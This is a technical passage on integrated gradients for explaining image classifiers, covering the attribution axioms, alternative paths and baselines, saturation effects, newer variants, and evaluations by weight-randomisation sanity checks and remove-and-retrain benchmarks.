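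The proof of completeness needs some care for networks with ReLU units, which have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness under the stronger conditions that the output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, which is true of common networks, and that it has a gradient at almost every point of the line itself.

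The second can fail, for example with the function max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient where x₁ = x₂. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. Software still returns an answer because it assigns a slope at kinks by convention. All the credit goes to x₂ if the code computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it uses the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. The total is right in both cases, but the computed attributions violate symmetry and implementation invariance.

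### Other paths, and an older problem about sharing costs

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. For any path γ(t) that runs from the baseline at t = 0 to the image at t = 1, one can define

A_i^γ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i × γ_i′(t) dt

These are the *path methods*. Their attributions all add up to the same total, but they can divide it differently. Take F = x₁x₂ again, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas show that when the path is drawn in the unit square, x₁ gets the area under it and x₂ gets the area above it. The straight line gives ½ to each. Raising x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

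Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. Suppose two towns share a waterworks and have to split its cost, which depends on how much water each needs. Under the rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, we imagine both towns' demand growing in proportion from zero to its actual level, and charge each town the marginal cost of its water at every stage. The formula for a town's charge is the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero, where cost replaces the class score and demand replaces brightness.

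Another rule, the Shapley value, adds participants one at a time and charges each one the increase in cost when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Applying this rule to a classifier requires choosing values for absent pixels. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a version called Baseline Shapley, which gives absent features their baseline values.

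Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example F = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller value, so only x₁ has a non-zero slope and integrated gradients give it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley value is calculated by changing one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. The first change has no effect because the other feature is still zero, and the second raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½), which reflects that both features are necessary, whereas (1, 0) reflects that x₁ limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

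The practical argument for integrated gradients is that they take less computation than the Shapley value, which averages each pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels can be added. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the number of orders is the factorial of 10,000, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The Shapley value also requires outputs for images in which some pixels have their real values and the rest are black, and these images may be unlike any the network saw in training.

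### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms. Later work found both uniqueness claims false as stated.

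Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, claimed that only path methods always satisfy a certain set of axioms, relying on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the theorem covers only costs that never fall when demand rises, and only charges that are never negative. A class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and some methods that Friedman's theorem excluded then satisfy the axioms too.

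Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes from the baseline through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input. F does not change along the first segment. Along the second, x₁ rises while x₂ = 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1. Along the third, x₂ falls back to 0 while x₁ = 1, which gives x₂ a score of −1. The scores correctly sum to 0, since F is 0 at both the baseline and the input, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But x₂ gets −1 even though it has the same value in the input as in the baseline. The class that Friedman's theorem describes contains only paths on which no pixel reverses direction, and averages of such paths, none of which can give a negative score here.

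An extra axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, fixes this. It requires that no pixel get a negative score if moving any pixel from its baseline value towards its value in the image never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no pixel's value turns back. They extended the result to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that almost all the paths cross the function's kinks without running along them.

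The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. The symmetry axiom applies only to pixels that have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Where the values differ, the path is free to bend. Lerma and Lucas give a formula for paths that are straight whenever the axiom applies and generally curved otherwise. For the two-pixel example above, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), their path is

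γ(t) = (t², t + t²)

The score levels off at t = ⅔, where the path reaches (4/9, 10/9). The attributions are then 4/9 and 5/9 instead of ½ and ½. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight-line path, which is still the simplest choice.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with *affine scale invariance*, which says that a change of units should not affect the attributions. Let T rescale and shift one input, as in a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and let F∘T⁻¹ be the model adjusted to the new units. Then

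A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

The curved path violates this axiom. Measuring the second pixel in units twice as large changes the input to (1, 1), straightens the path, and changes the attributions from 4/9 and 5/9 to ½ and ½. Under the axiom, rescaling every pixel that differs from the baseline so that it runs from 0 to 1 leaves the attributions unchanged. These pixels then all have equal values at both ends of the path, so they must move together to preserve symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method whose path never turns back and whose attributions preserve symmetry and don't depend on units.

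The result still depends heavily on the words "a single path", because they exclude the Shapley value. Another theorem in the paper drops those words and singles out integrated gradients by linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and *proportionality*. Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Take F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients give ¼ and ¾, in proportion to the inputs. The Shapley value gives ½ and ½, because either input alone is enough for the full output. Proportionality seems fair for investors in a common fund, but it is much less obvious that a pixel three times as bright deserves three times the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining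 models.

One of their other two results replaces proportionality with a rule for comparing pixels by their slopes, and the other replaces it with a rule for dividing the value of a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Several sets of axioms therefore lead to the same formula, which supports using it. But someone who prefers the Shapley value can reject an axiom in each set, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt there is a single best attribution method.

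### What the axioms leave open

The axioms govern how a method divides up the output, but a useless map can satisfy nearly all of them. Suppose a method gives every pixel the same score, (F(x) − F(x′))/n, where n is the number of pixels. The resulting map is uniformly grey, yet the method satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance, symmetry and sensitivity (a). It fails only sensitivity (b), which requires a score of zero for any pixel the function ignores. In a trained image classifier, almost every pixel has at least a slight effect on the output, so sensitivity (b) may not determine the score of any pixel.

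A high score also doesn't mean that removing the pixel would change the output. In the two-pixel example, each pixel scores 0.5, but setting only the first to zero gives F(0, 2) = 1, and setting only the second to zero gives F(1, 0) = 1. The output stays at 1 in both cases and drops to 0 only when both pixels are removed. The score of 0.5 is each pixel's share of the increase in output as both brighten together from black, not the effect of removing that pixel alone.

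The axioms do not fully rule out artefacts of the attribution method, because other baselines, and averages over other paths, satisfy the same axioms and give different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that anything odd in a map must come from the data or the network is therefore too strong. Their best example of finding a fault relied on examining the architecture as well as the map. In a second chemistry network, they saw that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

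## Why can integrated gradients mislead on images?

A pixel's attribution is its change from the baseline multiplied by its average slope along the path. Each part of this calculation can make the map of a photograph misleading. The baseline determines which pixels can receive any attribution, the multiplication copies the photograph's light and dark areas onto the map, and the average includes slopes from images unlike real photographs.

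### A black pixel against a black baseline

Like gradient × input, integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero, however much the model relies on it, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale that an Inception V4 network classified correctly. The map leaves out the black parts of the whale. They also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar would get a score of zero for its contribution to the model's warning.

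Using a black baseline means treating black as the absence of a feature, even though black in a photograph is a colour that can be evidence like any other.

For example, let the score be the contrast between two pixels, F = x₂ − x₁, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is (0, 1), so F = 1, and the dark pixel matters as much as the bright one. Different baselines give these attributions:

| Baseline | Pixel values | F at the baseline | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
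|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blurred copy of the image | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise, averaged over many draws | 0.5 on average | 0 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum distance | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The black and white baselines give opposite maps, but both have a score of zero, so the usual advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help to choose between them.

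The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its value in the image. No pixel can then match the baseline, but the baseline contains much information about the image, so it does not represent missing information. A blurred copy does this better. However, blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the middle of a plain area scores close to zero even if the model relies on its colour.

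A single noise baseline can match some of the image's pixels by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues average over many. The kind of noise matters too. If the noise is centred on the image itself and values are not clipped to the valid range, every pixel's attribution for a linear score averages to zero because the upward and downward changes cancel.

*Expected gradients*, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses real training images as baselines:

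EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ]

The average E runs over random training images x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the total converges more slowly than for integrated gradients. Linearity and sensitivity (b) still hold, and the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output on the training images.

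Expected gradients don't fully solve the problem. For a linear score, a pixel's expected gradient is its weight times its difference from the average training value, so a pixel of average brightness gets an attribution of zero. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background.

Experiments have not identified a single best baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does.

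In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov et al. (2021) compared maps with human annotations of the relevant region. They measured the chance that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so a random map would score about 0.5. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random baselines. On retinal scans, the black baseline did better, with 0.833 against 0.791 for random.

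### The photograph shows through the map

Suppose a photograph shows a bright bird, with pixel values of 0.9, on a dark background of 0.1, and the average slopes are noise, all of size 0.01 with random signs. With a black baseline, the attributions have size 0.009 on the bird and 0.001 on the background. The map shows the bird nine times as bright as its surroundings, although the slopes contain no information about where the bird is. With a white baseline, the same slopes would make the background stand out instead.

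The multiplication can also hide a real signal. If one background pixel has an average slope of 0.05, five times that of every other pixel, its attribution is only 0.005, less than that of any pixel on the bird.

Completeness depends on the factor, so removing it is not a simple fix. In a linear model, a dark pixel does add little to the score compared with black. But a recognisable outline is not evidence that the model found the object, and experiments found similar outlines even when the network's weights were randomised. A simple precaution is to look at the average slopes without the factor as well.

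*Local Path Integration for Attribution* connects counter-intuitive maps with a 2019 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that path methods generally lack *weak dependence*. A method with this property gives the same map for all images in the same linear region of a piecewise linear model. Integrated gradients can give two such images different maps because their pixel values differ.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared integrated gradients with an edge detector that scores each pixel by its average difference from its eight neighbours and never uses the model. The edge detector agreed with human annotations almost as well as integrated gradients did on ImageNet (0.610 against 0.655), and better on Open Images, another photograph collection (0.606 against 0.557). This is another reason not to judge a map by how well it finds the object. Integrated gradients did score higher on Open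 Images, 0.694 to 0.537, in a second test that reveals only the highlighted regions and records the model's confidence.

Sturmfels and colleagues built a case in which a sensible-looking map is wrong. They used handwritten digits with a patch in the top-left corner whose brightness encoded the class. A network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector outlined the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner.

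### Slopes collected along the way

Halfway along a straight path from a black baseline, the image is the original photograph at half brightness. If the baseline is another photograph, the halfway image looks like a double exposure. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that such images generally lie outside the training distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, raised a similar objection to the Shapley value, but it applies to integrated gradients too.

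A model's behaviour on these images can change the map. Take the score

F = x₁ + 3x₂x₁(1 − x₁)

with a black baseline and the image (1, 1). When x₁ is 0 or 1, x₂ has no effect. It matters only at intermediate brightness, where its slope reaches 0.75. Integrated gradients give each pixel ½. Yet blacking out x₂ in the actual image leaves the score at 1, while blacking out x₁ reduces it to 0. Half the credit goes to a pixel that matters only in images the model may never encounter.

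Slopes can also add noise where the output has already levelled off, because large positive and negative terms can cancel in the total but still show on the map. Consider

F = min(5x₁, 1) + 2(x₂ − x₃)

on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The second and third pixels brighten together, so their effects cancel. The output rises from 0 to 1 in the first fifth of the path, entirely because of x₁, and then stays flat. Integrated gradients give 1, 2 and −2, so the pixel responsible for the whole rise gets the smallest score. The other two scores do describe a real sensitivity, since blacking out x₂ alone would lower F by 2. But they are a poor account of how the output got from 0 to 1, and four-fifths of each comes from the flat stretch.

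Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this happens in trained networks. For each of 2,500 ImageNet images, they split the path where the logit first exceeded 90% of its total rise. They then compared the sizes of the two resulting maps, treating each map as a vector and taking its ℓ2 length:

| Network | Average position of the split | Size of the later map relative to the earlier one |
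|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The part of the path that accounted for only a tenth of the rise therefore contributed more to the map than the rest did. In the three-pixel example, with the split at one-fifth, the ratio is about 2. The maps from the two parts also differed in direction. For Inception-v3, their cosine similarity was only 0.26, where 1 means identical proportions. The complete map was closer to the later part's map (0.88) than to the earlier part's (0.63).

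The simplest remedy is to stop integrating at the split, which Miglani and colleagues call *Split IG*. They tested it by blacking out the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels and measuring the area between the two curves of model output, where a larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the earlier part of the path, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the later part. The order was the same for the other networks. Attributions from the earlier part also changed less when they added small random perturbations to the image.

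Split IG's scores add up to only 90% of the output change. The method also lacks linearity, because the position of the split depends on the function. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also gives more weight to the part of the path where the output changes, and shows an image for which the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gives a clear map. Using the probability instead of the logit reduces noise from late in the path mainly when the probability ends up close to 1. If it levels off at 0.6, the logit's slope is still multiplied by P(1 − P) = 0.24.

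Kapishnikov and colleagues explain why the gradients stay large. In the image they examined, the gradient was about ten times as long as its component along the path, so most of it was perpendicular to the path. They also found that these gradients were correlated from one step to the next, so averaging did not cancel them.

### Changing the path

Sarpong and Commey sort most variants of integrated gradients by whether they change the baseline or the path. *Guided IG*, the method that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, chooses its path using the model:

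1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the image, and add each one's slope times its change to its score.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the image.

In the example with x₂ active only at intermediate brightness, x₂ has a slope of zero at the start, so the path changes it first and its attribution is zero. The path then changes x₁, which receives the full attribution of 1. No choice of path helps in the three-pixel example, because the score there is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, so every path gives attributions of 1, 2 and −2.

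On ImageNet with Inception, agreement with the annotations rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, and recovered to 0.863 only when the researchers forced the path back to the straight line at 20 points. A freer path is therefore not always better. In another test, which needs no annotations, they followed a loop from an image through two random points and back, for which they argue every pixel's total should be zero. Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter that of integrated gradients.

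Guided IG keeps completeness, implementation invariance and both sensitivity axioms, and Kapishnikov and colleagues give a proof of symmetry. They leave additivity for further study, but a small example shows that linearity fails. For F = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁ at (1, 1), Guided IG gives scores of 1.1 and 0. If linearity held, adding 0.2x₂ to the function would change the scores to 1.1 and 0.2, but the added term reverses the order in which the pixels move, and the scores become 0.1 and 1.2.

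Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose a path from the image alone. They treat the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns:

x − x′ = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Patterns with large σ are usually broad shapes, while those with small σ are usually fine texture and noise. *Spectral IG* introduces the strongest patterns first, so that the network has a recognisable shape to respond to before fine detail arrives. In the recommended setting, pattern k begins to appear at α = 0.6(1 − σ_k/σ₁) and is complete once α has increased by another 0.4. The strongest pattern therefore appears between 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between about 0.6 and 1.

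The path does not depend on the model, so linearity still holds. Completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance also hold, but the ordinary symmetry axiom can fail. Kim and colleagues describe all the guarantees of integrated gradients as preserved, but the symmetry they prove is geometric. If mirroring an image never changes the model's output, mirroring the image also mirrors its map.

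In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and a black one at the bottom right, the two top pixels are equally bright. If the score is their product, they are also interchangeable. When only the largest pattern has been added, the top-left pixel has a value of 1.17, the other two white pixels 0.72, and the black pixel 0.45. If the patterns are added strictly one after the other, the top-left pixel gets an attribution of 0.28 and the top-right pixel gets 0.72, instead of ½ each.

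Pixel values in the example also reverse direction along the path, so Spectral IG doesn't satisfy non-decreasing positivity either. A pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline can even get a non-zero score if it brightens and darkens again along the path. The value of 1.17 is outside the valid range, so this path also contains unnatural images.

Spectral IG nevertheless performed well in tests. Kim and colleagues scored each method by adding pixels in order of attribution, removing them in the same order, and subtracting the removal score from the insertion score. On ImageNet with InceptionV3, Spectral IG scored 0.378, compared with 0.303 for Guided IG and 0.192 for integrated gradients. It scored highest in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and took about 16% longer than integrated gradients. The researchers caution that their mathematical argument for the order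 of the patterns does not guarantee faithfulness, and their main experiments still use a black baseline.

### Changing the weights

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines placed along it. A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the image. If the positions are uniformly random, the gradient at α counts for a share α of them, so the average is

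PS-IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Gradients near the original baseline get little weight, while those near the image get almost full weight. This weighting takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients.

If each slope is a fixed signal plus noise that is independent at every point of the path, the method's weighting by α multiplies the noise variance by ∫₀¹ α² dα = ⅓. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on three simple functions of three variables, with artificial noise and 1,000 trials each, but did not test images.

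The weights shrink the signal as well as the noise, which makes the noise reduction less useful. If the true slope is constant, its contribution falls to ∫₀¹ α dα = ½, while the noise's typical size falls only to √⅓ ≈ 0.58, so the signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. The weighting helps when the signal lies near the image, but the logits that Miglani and colleagues measured rose mostly in the first part of the path, near the baseline. In the three-pixel example, path-sampled IG changes the scores from 1, 2 and −2 to 0.1, 1 and −1. The pixel responsible for the rise now gets a tenth of x₂'s score instead of half.

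Path-sampled IG satisfies linearity, symmetry, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but not completeness. Its scores sum to F(x) minus the average output along the path. This difference can be zero even when the image and the baseline have different outputs, so sensitivity (a) can also fail.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, drop the multiplication by pixel change. At each step along the path, they take the change in output and divide it among the inputs using the weights

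w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

Here g_i is the slope for input i, and τ sets how evenly the weights are spread across the inputs. In experiments, τ = 3 worked well across several networks. The weights always sum to 1, so completeness holds. A black pixel can now receive a nonzero score against a black baseline, and the photograph's brightness no longer multiplies the map directly.

The weights violate sensitivity (b) because they are all positive. With slopes of 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 3, the weights are 0.16, 0.23 and 0.61, so an input that the model ignores gets 16% of the change. They also violate linearity, which requires the proportions to stay the same when the output doubles. Doubling the output doubles the slopes, and the weights become 0.005, 0.018 and 0.977.

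The main result is that the map is more stable under small random changes to the image. On ResNet101, its largest change was about 8,000 times smaller than for integrated gradients, largely because its scores are small. On the one stability measure that adjusts for the map's overall size, the improvement was about 28-fold. Greater stability doesn't prove that the map is better, because as τ grows the map approaches a uniform grey, which is very stable but gives no information about individual pixels.

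Other tests show that the map still contains useful information at τ = 3. On ResNet101, its overlap with the object, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.162, compared with 0.078 for integrated gradients. The insertion score rose from 0.395 to 0.489, although integrated gradients did slightly better on a test that restores pixels to a blurred image, at 0.684 against 0.661. When Myana and colleagues also restored the sign of each slope, overlap rose to 0.251 but the insertion score fell to 0.311. The map then matched the object better but was worse at identifying the pixels that restore the model's confidence.

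Even with the new weights, the results still depend on the baseline. When Myana and colleagues replaced the black baseline with Gaussian noise, the overlap barely changed on ResNet101, from 0.162 to 0.158, but fell from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, a transformer.

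## Which method holds up better when tested on ordinary classifiers?

Neither method does better in every test. Saliency maps depend more visibly on the network's weights and are more reliable for questions about very small changes to an image. Integrated gradients are harder to disturb by altering the image. Both do badly when researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels and train a new classifier on what is left.

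### Resetting the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps from before and after. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input until every layer was random, which took 17 stages for an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

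One measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Saliency maps passed because they changed substantially as the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative slopes at every ReLU on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random.

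Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks, the maps of a photograph of a junco still showed a recognisable bird. The rank correlation also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

Both results can be true because resetting the weights alters only the slopes, not the pixel changes that multiply them. Take eight pixels, four bright ones with a value of 0.8 and four dark ones with a value of 0.1, and a black baseline. Suppose every average slope is 1 or −1, and resetting the weights flips half of the signs:

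| Pixels | Attributions, trained network | Attributions, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Four bright (0.8) | 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8 |
| Four dark (0.1) | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 |

The two maps have identical absolute values, so their rank correlation is 1 when signs are ignored, but it is exactly 0 when signs are kept. A heatmap of absolute values therefore still shows the bright shape, even though the network has changed completely.

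In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its saliency maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Many values in the integrated gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

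Gradient maps can also show the edges in an image when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single random convolutional filter, followed by ReLU units and a sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern stays the same across a plain area and changes at an edge, so edges show up on the saliency map.

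### A reply from the inventors of integrated gradients

Two of the three people who proposed integrated gradients had already objected to an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) re-examined the paper's results for handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero whatever the network. These zeros alone are enough to produce a high correlation, since two unsigned maps with zeros in the same 80% of places have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if they are unrelated elsewhere.

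When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomized. They got almost the same number, 0.42, by multiplying digit images by random vectors, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the network. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. They also found that the sum of the attributions approached zero as the weights became random. Viewers cannot see this change because each heatmap is rescaled to the full range of brightness.

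Sundararajan and Taly's reply corrects how the attributions were measured more than it defends the usual unsigned heatmap. Signed attributions depend on the trained weights, but an unsigned heatmap can mostly show the photograph. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

### Problems with the randomisation test

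Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the classification task. When an image contains only a digit, a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore do not show that the attribution method ignores the model.

They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the network had to use. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The maps of a network trained to about 77% accuracy highlighted the relevant photograph, while those of a random network highlighted both. This was true of plain gradients and of guided backpropagation, the method that had failed the original test.

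Yona and Greenfeld did not test integrated gradients, but their design would suit the method well because it multiplies gradients by pixel values. Both photographs therefore stay visible under random weights, and only the gradients could make one stand out.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the test itself. The first is that it rewards noise. Researchers often compare the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works on small patches. One of its factors is

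(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, a covariance of 0.5 makes this factor about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 makes it nearly 0. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about 0, so they get an almost perfect score on a test that asks for dissimilar maps. The speckle in an ordinary saliency map helps it to pass for the same reason.

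The second fault is that resetting the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the grass, so a correct map should leave it dark both before and after the reset. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and the next layer combines them with random weights. If the larger group's total contribution is positive, the smaller group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the output can stay similar. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones.

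They also used a different test to compare the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the probability fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomisation test. They advise using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check for whether a map responds to the weights at all, and not to rank methods that pass. By that standard, gradients and signed integrated gradients both pass, so the randomisation test can't show which is better.

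### Removing pixels and training again

One way to test a map is to erase the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier fails, but the classifier may fail simply because it has never seen images with erased pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

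Their benchmark, *ROAR* (for "remove and retrain"), allows for this:

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

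If a map has found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly, so low accuracy is a good result for the attribution method. The controls are a random ranking and the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that never uses the model. With 90% of the pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) |
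|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 29.4 | 14.9 | 27.8 |

Gradients did slightly better than integrated gradients on all three datasets, but both did worse than choosing pixels at random. This was partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed score, so pixels with strongly negative scores were among the last removed. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by the magnitude of their scores alone, both methods did slightly better than random. Saliency maps usually discard the signs, so the worse-than-random result does not quite apply to them.

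*Squared SmoothGrad* scores the pixels in 15 noisy copies of the image, squares the scores and averages them. Averaging without squaring did not help. With ordinary SmoothGrad on gradients, the new network still reached 65.0% accuracy on Birdsnap after 90% of the pixels were removed, almost as high as with none removed. Squaring stops slopes of opposite sign from cancelling, so the squared version can pick out pixels where the slope is large but unstable. Hooker and colleagues saw that it tended to remove whole objects, while the basic methods removed scattered pixels.

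This last observation suggests another explanation for the good scores. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can often predict a scattered missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a large hole. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, the smoothest maps did best, and the researchers' own method caught up when they smoothed its maps. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found integrated gradients weak at picking out important pixels on CIFAR-10, despite the axioms they satisfy.

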